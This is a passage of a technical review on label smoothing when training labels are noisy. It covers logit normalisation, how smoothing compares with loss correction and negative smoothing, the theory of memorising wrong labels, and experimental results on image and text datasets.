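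The same imbalance arises with single trusted labels. Smoothing pushes the model's top logit up when the label disagrees with the model, which is the error amplification that Zhou and colleagues describe, and down when the label agrees. For the student that always prefers the longer answer, smoothing would partly reinforce its confident mistakes on about 200 trusted pairs and weaken its confident right answers on the other 800 or so. This could worsen the student's ranking by confidence, which would matter to any method that weights labels by that confidence. This is conjecture, because these experiments smoothed every label, not just a trusted subset.

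### Repairing the ranking

Temperature scaling doesn't solve this problem. With two classes it never changes the order of the confidences, and with more it isn't designed to. Xia and colleagues instead recommend logit normalisation, a method from earlier work by Cattelan and Silva. It leaves the model's answers alone and only replaces the score that decides whether to accept them. The steps are:

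1. Subtract the mean of the logits from each logit.
2. Divide the largest result by the p-norm of all of them, (Σ|v_k|^p)^(1/p), where v_k are the results of the first step.
3. Accept the answer if this score passes a threshold. The developer chooses p, from 1 to 8, by testing which value ranks best on held-out labelled data.

Two four-class predictions with centred logits of (3, −1, −1, −1) and (4, 1, −2.5, −2.5) both give the top class a softmax probability of about 95%. Dividing the top logit by the L2 norm of the logits (p = 2) gives the first a score of 0.87 and the second 0.74, so a rising threshold rejects the second prediction before the first. The second also has the higher top logit, which in a smoothed model is a sign of a likely mistake.

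On ImageNet, this recovered nearly all of the selective performance lost to smoothing, and the smoothed models kept their lower overall error. It made little difference to models trained on hard targets, whose top logits contain no such extra information. It didn't always work on street scenes, where some large areas of wrongly labelled pixels still had high confidence. The new score isn't a probability, so a developer who also needs calibrated confidence must produce it separately.

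Logit normalisation can't help when there are only two answers. After the first step, the two logits are always equal and opposite, say v and −v, so every pair gets the same score, 2^(−1/p). Skipping the first step doesn't give a dependable score either, because the loss depends only on the difference between the logits and doesn't constrain their average. For a two-way choice, training on hard trusted targets and then applying temperature scaling seems safer for getting calibrated confidence, since rescaling can't change the ranking.

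Another approach is to change the training penalty. A negative α would reverse the uneven push, but Xia and colleagues show that the loss then has no minimum, and they couldn't train stably enough to test it. Zhou and colleagues' method, MaxSup, looks more promising in theory. It pushes the top logit down by α(1 − 1/K) whether the answer is right or wrong, so it lacks the imbalance that Xia and colleagues blame. Zhou and colleagues also object that logit normalisation leaves the network's features compressed. Their experiments cover accuracy, features and calibration, but not selective classification, so we don't yet know whether MaxSup is any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

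## What does smoothing do in theory when some labels are wrong?

Smoothing a label has the same average effect as occasionally flipping it at random. In 2020 Lukasik and colleagues described two competing intuitions about smoothing when some labels are already wrong. It might help by keeping a model from becoming too sure of any single label, or it might do harm by adding more noise. Both intuitions have theoretical support. The argument against smoothing is based on average targets over many similar examples, while the argument for it is based on how a network fits individual examples. Neither argument implies that smoothing can correct a labeller that is usually wrong about some kind of input.

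### Label noise already softens the targets

Suppose a labeller choosing between two classes is wrong with probability e, whatever the input. Over many similar examples, its labels give the true class an average target of 1 − e. Smoothing correct labels at rate α gives the true class a target of 1 − α/2, so noise at rate e softens the average target as much as smoothing at rate 2e.

Smoothing the noisy labels softens the average further. Noise shrinks the distance between the average target and 1/2 by a factor of 1 − 2e, and smoothing shrinks it again by a factor of 1 − α. Together they match smoothing correct labels at a total rate of

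1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − α)

In the worked case, the weak labels have e = 0.2. With α = 0.1, their total rate is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, and the average target for the better answer falls from 0.80 to 0.77, so most of the softening comes from labelling errors. The trusted labels have e = 0.02, so their total rate is only 0.136, and most of that comes from α.

The smoothing rate that matches a given noise rate depends on the number of classes, K. Replacing a share p of the labels with uniform random draws from the K classes makes p(K − 1)/K of them wrong, by the formula in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026). Noise at rate e therefore matches smoothing at rate Ke/(K − 1). A noise rate of 0.2 matches smoothing at 0.4 with two classes and about 0.22 with ten.

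### Loss correction sharpens instead

If noise has softened the targets too much, loss correction can sharpen them. It uses a table T, which lists how often each true class receives each label. One version, backward correction, computes the loss on an example as a weighted sum of the losses for all possible labels, with weights from the inverse of T. For two classes and e = 0.2, this turns an observed label into a target of 4/3 for the labelled class and −1/3 for the other. The label is right 80% of the time, so the average target for the true class is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, the same as with a correct label.

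Lukasik and colleagues put smoothing and backward correction into one framework, which they call label smearing. Write ℓ_k for the loss the model would have if the label were class k, and y for the observed label. Up to a constant factor, the two losses under symmetric noise are

smoothing: ℓ_y + α/((1 − α)K) · Σ ℓ_k

backward correction: ℓ_y − e/(K − 1) · Σ ℓ_k

Smoothing adds the uniform term to the loss, while backward correction subtracts it. The sum Σ ℓ_k is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability, so adding the term pulls predictions towards uniform and subtracting it pushes them away. Smoothing therefore does not work as a rough form of loss correction, because on average it moves the targets in the opposite direction.

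Forward correction leaves the labels unchanged and passes the model's predictions through T before comparing them with the labels. With e = 0.2, a model that is 99% sure of the true class then predicts a label matching that class with probability 79.4%, which is about how often such a label appears. The loss on a wrong label never exceeds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, however confident the model is, whereas ordinary cross-entropy is unbounded. The forward-corrected loss is a biased estimate of the loss on correct labels, but the best possible model is the same for both losses.

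### The best rate under noise

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, turned the argument about averages into a formula for α, with negative values allowed. Let α* be the best smoothing rate for correct labels. With two classes and symmetric noise, the noisy labels have the same average targets if their total rate equals α*:

1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − α) = α*

Solving for α gives

α = (α* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

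Noise has already done part of the smoothing, so the developer adds only the rest. At e = α*/2 nothing is left to add, and beyond that point the best rate is negative. With K classes the formula becomes

α = ((K − 1)α* − Ke) / ((K − 1) − Ke)

as long as e is below (K − 1)/K. The table shows some values:

| Noise rate e | Two classes, α* = 0.2 | Ten classes, α* = 0.2 | Two classes, α* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
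| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.03 | −0.67 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −0.20 | −1.5 |

The last column corresponds to loss correction. If hard targets are best for correct labels, the formula gives a smoothing rate of −2e/(1 − 2e). Wei and colleagues prove that, under symmetric noise, loss correction is negative smoothing at this rate. For e = 0.2, the rate is −0.67, which gives the earlier targets of 4/3 and −1/3.

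The formula assumes that α* is known, though finding it would require correct labels, and that the noise rate is known and doesn't depend on the input. It also compares expected losses, which average out the label errors. With a finite dataset the errors don't average out fully, and negative smoothing rates make this worse. Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the loss on the training data and the expected loss. Both terms of their bound are twice as large at α = −1 as with hard labels, so a negative smoothing rate may need considerably more data to work reliably.

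Unequal noise rates cause another problem. Suppose that class A's labels are wrong 10% of the time and class B's 30% of the time, and that α* = 0.2, so that the ideal average target is 0.9 for both. With hard labels, class A has an average of 0.9 but class B only 0.7. A rate of −1 would bring class B to 0.9 but push class A to 1.3. No single rate suits both. In Wei and colleagues' formula for the loss, this mismatch appears as an extra bias term, which applies to examples of the noisier class and has weight

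(e_B − e_A)(1 − α*) / (1 − 2e_A)

when the developer picks the best rate for class A. Here the weight is 0.2, which is exactly how far class B falls short. The result is a model that is too confident in the cleaner class and not confident enough in the other. Trusted and weak labels also have different noise rates, but there the developer knows which labels are which and can give each group its own α.

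An earlier theory, *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020), also derives an optimal amount of smoothing for noisy labels. It leaves open whether smoothing can help when there are no errors. Wei and colleagues don't settle this either, because they assume a positive α* and then look for it in data. This is the main question for trusted labels, which have so few errors that a theory based on label noise can justify only a small amount of smoothing.

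### Networks fit individual labels

Experiments have found positive smoothing rates useful even at noise levels where the formula gives negative ones. The averages don't account for this because they ignore a large network's ability to memorise individual training labels. Four correct labels and one wrong one average 0.8, but a network that can tell the five examples apart can predict all five labels, including the wrong one, with full confidence.

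Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, worked out how this happens in a simple case. Each input has two parts. One part is a signal that depends on the true class, and the other is random detail unique to that example. A fixed share of the labels is wrong from the start. The authors prove that gradient descent on a small two-layer network goes through two stages:

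1. The network learns the signal, which all examples share. It classifies every correctly labelled example correctly, and it gives the mislabelled examples their true class instead of their label.
2. To reduce the loss further, the network memorises the random detail of mislabelled examples, until it agrees with the wrong labels on a substantial share of them.

At the end of the first stage, test error can be close to zero. After the second, it is at least half the noise rate, or 10% if a fifth of the labels are wrong. This lower bound depends on an unusual test set. Every test input contains the random detail from some training example, plus fresh random noise of the same strength, so memorised errors do more harm than they might on entirely new inputs. The two stages also appeared in a larger network when Han and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a two-class image dataset. The network's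 agreement with the wrong labels first fell and then rose to 100%. Han and colleagues note that their proof covers only random errors, not errors that depend on the input.

This theory supports stopping early and discarding examples with a high loss, but it gives less support to smoothing. If the network gives the true class of a mislabelled example a probability of 95% at the end of the first stage, smoothing at α = 0.1 weakens the push towards the wrong label by only about 5%. The loss on this example is still lowest when the network predicts the wrong label, though with 95% confidence rather than 100%. Smoothing therefore does more to limit how strongly the network memorises an error than to prevent it from memorising the error.

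Memorisation is a bigger problem for loss correction. With targets of 4/3 and −1/3, the loss on a single example falls without limit as the model approaches certainty in the given label, so a network that can fit every label can drive its loss towards minus infinity by memorising them all, including the wrong ones. On one small dataset with 10% noise, Wei and colleagues measured an average loss of about −61,893 at a smoothing rate of −1.5, which is far below the rate of −0.25 that their formula recommended. For harder image datasets, they often trained with ordinary cross-entropy before switching to a negative rate.

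Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, found a gap in the usual argument for loss correction. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that, once the true class is known, the model's prediction has nothing to do with whether the label is wrong. A model that has memorised the label breaks this assumption. Liu then compared the methods on an input that appears only a few times in the training data, each time with an independent label. Suppose that it appears five times, with e = 0.2 and α = 0.1, and that the model exactly learns the average of its targets. Its probability for the true class is then:

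| Correct labels out of five | Hard labels | Smoothing | Loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Loss correction amplifies the influence of the majority label, while smoothing reduces it. Smoothing is therefore better when the majority is wrong, which happens about 6% of the time with five labels and 20% with one. Liu concludes that smoothing is safer for rare inputs and for very high noise. But Liu measures error as the chance that an answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities is wrong. If the model always gives its most likely answer, all three methods are right in the first row and wrong in the second.

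### Flipping labels afresh at every step

A different result comes closer to showing that softening helps. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied the same kind of two-part input, but with all labels correct and a signal that is weak compared with the random detail. At every training step, their method flips each label with a small probability p, independently of earlier steps.

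They prove that ordinary gradient descent fits the training labels almost perfectly in this setting but has a test error of at least 24%, because it memorises the random detail instead of learning the signal. With fresh flips, the training loss never gets close to zero, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²), where d is the size of each input part, n is the number of examples and C is a constant. This bound is tiny if d is much larger than n².

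The model learns an example's random detail only from that example, so each label flip undoes some of the memorisation, which then stays around a constant level. The model learns the signal from all the examples together, and at any step most of them have their correct labels, so the learned signal keeps growing until it determines the model's answer. In a simulation with 200 examples and p = 0.1, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy steadily improved.

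On average, flipping labels with probability 0.1 is the same as smoothing them at a rate of 0.2. But Huang and colleagues warn that training can differ, because the flips are random and smoothing is not. Their proof also requires a two-layer network with a particular activation function. It therefore doesn't establish that smoothing would work as well, but it does show that softening correct labels can improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to labelling errors. This makes the proof more relevant to trusted labels than most theory on label noise.

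### Smoothing as shrinkage

Lukasik and colleagues explain the effect of smoothing as regularisation. Smoothing shrinks the weights of a linear model trained on squared error, and they find a similar effect with cross-entropy. For a linear classifier, they prove that the uniform term smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when all the weights are zero. Smoothing therefore pulls the weights towards zero, much like an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

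They illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. They flipped 5% of the labels in the negative cluster to positive, which moved the boundary found by ordinary logistic regression towards that cluster. As they raised α, the boundary gradually moved back to the best position. An ℓ2 penalty had a similar effect.

Shrinkage can't be the full explanation, though, because shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change a two-class model's answers. To correct a boundary, smoothing has to change the weights' relative sizes. Lukasik and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open how smoothing is formally linked to shrinkage and how to reconcile that link with their finding that smoothing works in the opposite direction from loss correction.

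In 2026 Beck and colleagues described the change of direction more exactly. They stress that smoothing acts on each example separately, unlike an ℓ2 penalty, which ties all the examples together through the size of the weights. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, ordinary training moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. With any amount of smoothing, training instead moves towards the direction in which the logits cluster most tightly relative to their mean. They prove that for Gaussian data this direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule that uses the mean and covariance of all the data.

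Their proofs assume correct labels, but the result suggests why smoothing might help with wrong ones. A single mislabelled example near a widest-margin boundary can move it a long way, but has little effect on an average over thousands of examples. Symmetric noise multiplies the average of the labelled inputs by 1 − 2e and leaves their second moments unchanged, so with a quadratic loss and enough data, the best direction is the same as with correct labels. This derivation is for linear models, and it is unknown whether it carries over to deep networks.

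### Errors in the majority

Smoothing turns each class's average target q into (1 − α)q + α/K. For any α below 1, including negative values, a higher q gives a higher result, so the class with the highest average target stays the highest. Lukasik and colleagues use this to argue for smoothing, since it doesn't change which answers are best given enough data and a flexible enough model. But smoothing also can't make the true class's average target the highest if another class's was higher before smoothing.

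Under symmetric noise this limit does no harm, because the true class remains the most likely label until the noise rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that only this kind of noise preserves the most likely class on every problem. The noise rate may vary between inputs, but on each input all the wrong classes must be equally likely. If every input has one certain answer, the correct label only needs to be more likely than any other label on each input.

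Even harmless noise increases the number of examples needed to learn. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues measure the remaining signal as the distance of the noisy label probabilities from 1/2, divided by the same distance for the clean ones. With symmetric noise at rate e, this is 1 − 2e, or 0.6 at e = 0.2. In their bounds, the error from having limited data is inversely proportional to both this signal and the square root of the number of examples, so making up for the noise at e = 0.2 takes about 2.8 times as many examples.

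Where the most likely label is wrong, the signal is zero and more data doesn't help. If such inputs make up a share ε of the total and there are K classes, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K. A learner that knew which inputs were affected could reach that figure by guessing on them. Ignoring the noise leads to an excess error of at most ε plus a term that vanishes with more data, so elaborate methods can't do much better in the worst case. This result applies to simple models, and Zhu and colleagues note that large networks trained from scratch on noisy labels often overfit.

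The size of ε depends on the labeller. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs labelled by human annotators, about 40% of the labels are wrong. Yet Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong on no more than 4% of the images, because the annotators' mistakes are mostly scattered. The labeller that always prefers the longer answer has a noise rate of only 20%, but its ε is also 20%, so a student trained only on its labels can't be guaranteed an excess error below 10%.

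The trusted labels add information that this bound doesn't account for, but smoothing doesn't make better use of it. Where the longer answer is worse, wrong weak labels outnumber trusted ones nine to one, so with hard labels the average target for the better answer is about 0.10. Smoothing every label raises that average to 0.14 at α = 0.1 and to only 0.46 even at α = 0.9. If the weak labels' 20% noise were symmetric and α* were 0, the formula would give a rate of −0.67, which lowers the average to −0.17. Smoothing only the trusted labels at α = 0.1 gives 0.095, slightly less than with hard labels.

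## What have experiments with noisy labels found?

In experiments on images with random labelling errors, smoothing every label has usually given higher accuracy than hard labels, with gains from under one percentage point to about seven. Methods designed for noisy labels often gain much more, and smoothing can do serious harm when the errors depend on the input. The experiments below smoothed all labels, with no separate trusted set, so they are mainly evidence about smoothing weak labels.

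### Random errors in image labels

In 2020 Lukasik and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images:

| Data and noise | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 20% | 70.86% | 71.12% | 71.55% | 70.95% | 70.59% | – |
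| CIFAR-100, 40% | 50.67% | – | 52.86% | 55.90% | 56.49% | 54.98% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 37.58% | – | 39.43% | 42.39% | 44.38% | 42.35% |

Label smoothing gained at most 0.7 points on ImageNet, where forward correction did better, at 73.35%. Smoothing gained six to seven points on CIFAR-100, but at a rate of 0.6, far above the usual 0.1.

They also looked at what the network had learned about its own training images, using CIFAR-100 with 20% noise:

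| α | Correctly labelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: given (wrong) label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.75% | 39.92% | 17.88% |
| 0.1 | 87.99% | 48.58% | 12.27% |
| 0.2 | 88.27% | 53.01% | 8.32% |

With α = 0.2, the share of mislabelled images that the network classified correctly rose by 13 percentage points, and the network repeated the wrong label less than half as often. Smoothing therefore also reduced how many errors the network memorised, whereas the theory suggested it would mostly limit how confidently the network memorised them. The network, a ResNet-32, is small and memorised only 18% of the wrong labels even with hard targets. The reduction might be smaller in a network large enough to fit every label.

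### Calibration with noisy labels

When labels are correct, smoothing often removes most of the calibration error. On CIFAR-100 with noisy labels, Lukasik and colleagues found that it barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) at α = 0.1 (0.108, compared with 0.111 for hard labels) and raised it to 0.156 at α = 0.2. The wrong labels may have already softened the targets, so that a little more softening made the model underconfident. This is only a guess, because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

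Loss correction made calibration worse. At a setting of 0.1, its two versions had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.153 and 0.214. On mislabelled training images, both versions raised the network's confidence in the true class but also in the wrong label, whereas smoothing lowered both. A developer who needs to use the model's confidence scores as well as its answers may therefore prefer a small amount of smoothing to loss correction, even where loss correction is more accurate.

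### Negative rates

In 2022 Wei and colleagues compared rates from 0.8 down to −6 on a larger network, a ResNet-34. Their asymmetric noise moves a label to the next class in the list, so all of a class's errors land on one other class. The table gives test accuracy, with the best rate in brackets:

| Data and noise | Hard labels | Best positive rate | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no noise | 91.44% | 93.05% (0.4) | 93.55% (−0.4) |
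| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 85.08% | 88.88% (0.8) | 88.94% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 80.42% | 82.11% (0.6) | 84.52% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 75.34% | 74.21% (0.4) | 77.42% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20% | 88.32% | 90.49% (0.4) | 89.70% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 30% | 86.27% | 87.90% (0.4) | 88.33% (−0.4) |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 48.03% | 54.26% (0.4) | 58.35% (−4) |
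| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 38.11% | 41.57% (0.4) | 46.46% (−6) |

Positive smoothing beat hard labels in every setting except CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, but it beat negative smoothing only with 20% asymmetric noise. The advantage of negative smoothing grew with symmetric noise, as the formula for the best rate predicts, but the best rates in the experiments were far more extreme than the formula's. For ten classes and 20% noise, assuming hard labels are best for clean data, the formula gives a rate of −0.29, while the best rate in the experiments was −6.

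Negative smoothing worked only after a warm-up. Wei and colleagues first trained the network on hard labels for 120 epochs (passes through the data), then for 100 more at the chosen smoothing rate with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, a smoothing rate of −0.4 reached 19.71% accuracy without the warm-up and 89.60% with it. After the warm-up, accuracy depended little on the exact negative rate. Extreme rates may have done well partly because they produce larger steps, which could help in themselves when the learning rate is so low. With ten classes, a rate of −6 sets the labelled class's target at 6.4, so the gradient on its logit is always at least 5.4 in size, while a hard label's is never above 1.

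Negative smoothing may also make a model's confidence less useful for deciding which answers to trust. Wei and colleagues describe it as making the model more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong, but they measure confidence as the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the other classes. A low value on a wrong answer means that the model gives the true class almost no probability, and the model may still be very sure of its mistake.

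### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lukasik and colleagues (2020) concluded that label smoothing helps with label noise, while Wei and colleagues (2022) concluded that its advantage vanishes when noise is high. Their measurements differ less than these conclusions suggest. On CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, the best positive smoothing rate gained 5.8 points over hard labels in the 2020 study and 6.2 in the 2022 study. At 60% noise, the gains were 6.8 and 3.5 points, respectively.

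Much of the disagreement comes from the smoothing rates each team tried. Lukasik and colleagues didn't test negative smoothing, but they did test loss correction, which is equivalent to negative smoothing on average under symmetric noise, and loss correction generally gave their best accuracy. Wei and colleagues didn't test positive rates below 0.4 on these images. On CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, accuracy fell steadily from 74.21% to 73.16% as the rate rose from 0.4 to 0.8, so a rate of 0.1 might have come closer to the 75.34% reached with hard labels.

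The training schedule matters too. For every rate other than zero, Wei and colleagues report the better of two results, with and without the warm-up. They give no result for hard labels with the same warm-up. Their separate figures for CIFAR-100 at 40% noise suggest that this is important:

| Rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With warm-up | 51.27% | 52.88% | 54.36% | 56.97% | 57.45% | 58.47% |
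| Without warm-up | 54.78% | 52.83% | 51.40% | 40.30% | 22.63% | – |

If the trend in the first row is smooth, hard labels would score between 55% and 56% with the warm-up, well above their 48.03% in the main table and higher than any positive smoothing rate. Without the warm-up, a rate of 0.8 beat hard labels by almost seven points. One explanation is that smoothing mostly protects against memorisation late in training, so it adds little when the main training phase is short. This is an inference from the figures, and training on hard labels with the warm-up would test it directly.

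The result for clean CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Smoothing the labels gained more than 1.5 points over hard labels, and so did sharpening them. Since smoothing and sharpening move the targets in opposite directions, part of the gain probably comes from the extra training stage or from choosing the better result. The 1.6-point gain from smoothing is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a developer would gain by smoothing trusted labels.

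### Rates close to 1

Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, found that the best smoothing rate under symmetric noise can be as high as 0.8 or 0.9. They tested on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20% and 40% of the labels wrong. With ten classes, a rate of 0.9 gives a target of 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each of the others. Most negative rates also gave higher accuracy than hard labels.

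Their explanation is that such weak targets keep the network's parameters close to their starting values. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, they found that the parameters moved less as the smoothing rate rose from 0.9 to 0.99. Penalizing the distance from the starting values had a similar effect on the parameters and the accuracy.

They also prove a bound on test error by approximating a very wide network with kernel regression, a simpler method. In this approximation, as in a linear model trained on squared error, training with every label smoothed predicts the same top class as training on hard labels. The proof therefore shows that a network can still learn from nearly uniform targets, but it doesn't explain why they would work better than hard ones. Slower learning over a limited number of epochs could explain that, in which case smoothing would again be a substitute for stopping early.

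Rates this high don't seem safe in general. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, 0.8 was the best positive rate at 20% noise but the worst at 60%. Such high rates also produce probabilities that are far too low to use as they are.

### Different smoothing for each class or example

*Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduces online label smoothing, which replaces the uniform part of the target with a soft label learned for each class. After each epoch, a class's soft label becomes the average of the network's predictions on the examples of that class that it classified correctly. The next epoch's loss combines this soft label with the hard one. On clean labels, the method raised accuracy over hard labels by 1.57 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet, each measured on one network. Zhang and colleagues also report that it is more robust to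 noisy labels than other kinds of smoothing.

They say this is because the average includes only examples where the network's prediction matches the label, which excludes many random errors. It wouldn't exclude systematic errors. If a student has learned to prefer longer answers from a labeller that always prefers them, its predictions match the wrong labels, and those examples count towards the average.

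Adaptive smoothing gives each example its own smoothing rate. Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, set the rate to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the label, so a label with a probability of 0.9 gets a rate of 0.1. Early in training, networks usually assign lower probabilities to wrong labels than to correct ones, so wrong labels get more smoothing.

The full method, ALASCA, also averages the network's outputs over epochs to stabilize the smoothing rates, and it applies the smoothed loss to small extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers, while the main classifier trains on the original labels. Its theory extends the idea of smoothing as shrinkage from linear models to a network's features. Under certain assumptions, the uniform part of the loss makes the features change less when the input changes, which makes isolated wrong labels harder to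 fit.

Researchers can also smooth a model's own predictions before using them as targets. In *Teaching with Soft Label Smoothing for Mitigating Noisy Labels in Facial Expressions*, Lukov, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to agree with a running average of itself as well as with the given labels. Their smoothing keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the averaged network's more likely classes and gives all the unlikely classes the same small probability. With 30% symmetric noise and seven expressions, accuracy was 85.13% without smoothing, 85.43% with ordinary smoothing and 86.94% with theirs. Ordinary smoothing's gain over no smoothing amounts to about nine of the 3,068 test images. Their method also halved the share of wrong training labels that the network repeated, from 28% to 14%, much as ordinary smoothing did in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

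### Two-class data and text

Wei and colleagues' experiments on small two-class datasets are the most like a choice between two answers. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the best of four positive smoothing rates changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.6 points on the six datasets they report. With correct labels, the change was between −0.2 and +0.7 points. These figures probably overstate the benefit because they use whichever rate did best on the test data. Negative rates helped on some of the datasets and hurt on others, even at 20% noise.

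On text, the same study found no benefit from smoothing at all. It used AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, and symmetric noise:

| Noise rate | α = 0.2 | Hard labels | Formula's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.79% | 88.20% | 88.20% (0) |
| 10% | 86.99% | 87.79% | 88.00% (−0.15) |
| 20% | 85.67% | 86.80% | 87.75% (−0.36) |
| 30% | 83.47% | 85.24% | 87.21% (−0.67) |
| 40% | 81.04% | 82.39% | 86.43% (−1.14) |

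On this task, hard labels were best on clean data. Given that result, the formula's smoothing rate for each noise level was the best or very nearly the best of those tested. At 40% noise, smoothing at that rate recovered about 70% of the accuracy that hard labels had lost. The formula seems to be a better guide for this task than for the larger image datasets.

In a more recent text study, *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) tried smoothing rates from 0 to 0.2 and found that 0.1 worked best, with worse predictions from 0.15 upwards. They trained a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether a sentence is too complex for a children's encyclopedia. They labelled every sentence from Wikipedia as complex and every sentence from Vikidia, its counterpart for children, as simple. Many of these labels are wrong because Wikipedia articles also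 contain simple sentences.

Khallaf and Sharoff measured performance by AUROC, here for ranking complex sentences above simple ones. In English, AUROC rose from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.81. In French, with about six times as much data, it rose from 0.92 to 0.94. Besides smoothing the labels, they used a confidence threshold to find doubtful sentences, and removed 20% of the English data and 25% of the French before the final training. In English, a different filter reached 0.92 after removing less than 1% of the sentences, so the choice of sentences to remove probably mattered more than the smoothing. The study supports 0.1 as a sensible smoothing rate for this kind of pipeline, but it doesn't show how much smoothing contributes alone.

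### Smoothing compared with other methods

Early-learning regularisation, a method from 2020, shows how much accuracy smoothing leaves unrecovered. It adds a penalty that keeps the network's prediction for each example close to a running average of its earlier predictions. Since memorisation comes late in training, the average tends to favour the true class. Wei and colleagues compared the best test accuracy that each method reached:

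| Data and symmetric noise | Hard labels | Smoothing | Negative smoothing | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.45% | 90.24% | 89.05% | 92.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 82.72% | 83.78% | 84.85% | 91.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 74.04% | 75.01% | 77.82% | 88.86% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.20% | 55.17% | 58.47% | 68.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.27% | 41.63% | 46.58% | 60.49% |

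On CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, smoothing gave about 60% of the gain that early-learning regularisation did. At 60% noise it gave only 7%, or one point out of nearly 15. Smoothing was about one point better than hard labels in this comparison but about one point worse in the earlier table, so it seems to have made no clear difference at that noise level.

The methods differ less in accuracy when the labelling errors are real. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, with an estimated 38.5% of the labels wrong. Wei and colleagues report accuracies of 68.94% for hard labels, 73.44% for smoothing and 74.24% for negative smoothing, and Ko and colleagues list 74.81% for an extended version of early-learning regularisation. On the noisiest version of the human-labelled CIFAR-10N, smoothing reached 82.76% and negative smoothing 82.99%, against 77.69% for hard labels.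 On the 100-class CIFAR-100N, smoothing gained only 0.3 points over hard labels, and negative smoothing gained 3.1. Wei and colleagues took the hard-label results from a public leaderboard, so differences in training may account for some of these gains.

Clothing1M also includes 50,000 training images whose labels people have checked, so it is well suited to testing the smoothing of trusted labels. But both teams left those images out and trained only on the images with noisy labels.

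### Errors that depend on the input

Most of these experiments used symmetric noise, which a network can fit only by memorising individual examples, so anything that slows memorisation helps. A weak model's errors often follow a pattern, which a student can learn from many examples at once, just as it learns the correct answers.

Ko and colleagues tested something closer to this on CIFAR-10. They gave each image its own probability of a wrong label, averaging 40%, and made the choice of wrong class depend on the image's features. The table compares this with random noise:

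| Noise | Hard labels | Uniform smoothing | Adaptive smoothing | Full ALASCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 78.2% | 69.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 85.0% | 78.7% | 85.1% | 90.3% |
| Input-dependent, 40% | 74.1% | 59.2% | 74.8% | 81.4% |

Uniform smoothing did worst with input-dependent errors, where it scored 15 points below hard labels. It also lost nearly nine points at 50% symmetric noise, far more than in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, so the kind of error probably isn't the whole explanation. Ko and colleagues don't give the uniform smoothing rate alongside these results, and a high rate could explain some of the loss. They took the hard-label results for symmetric and asymmetric noise from an earlier paper, but ran hard labels themselves for the input-dependent test.

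Other methods also failed when errors depended on the input. A loss function designed to resist noise beat hard labels by almost three points at 20% symmetric noise, but fell to 55.7% accuracy with input-dependent errors. Early-learning regularisation still helped, reaching 79.8%. Adaptive smoothing alone was not clearly better than hard labels, whose accuracy varied by about three points between runs. When Ko and colleagues applied uniform smoothing through the extra classifiers, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 77.0%, so the harm seems to come largely from smoothing the main classifier's own targets.

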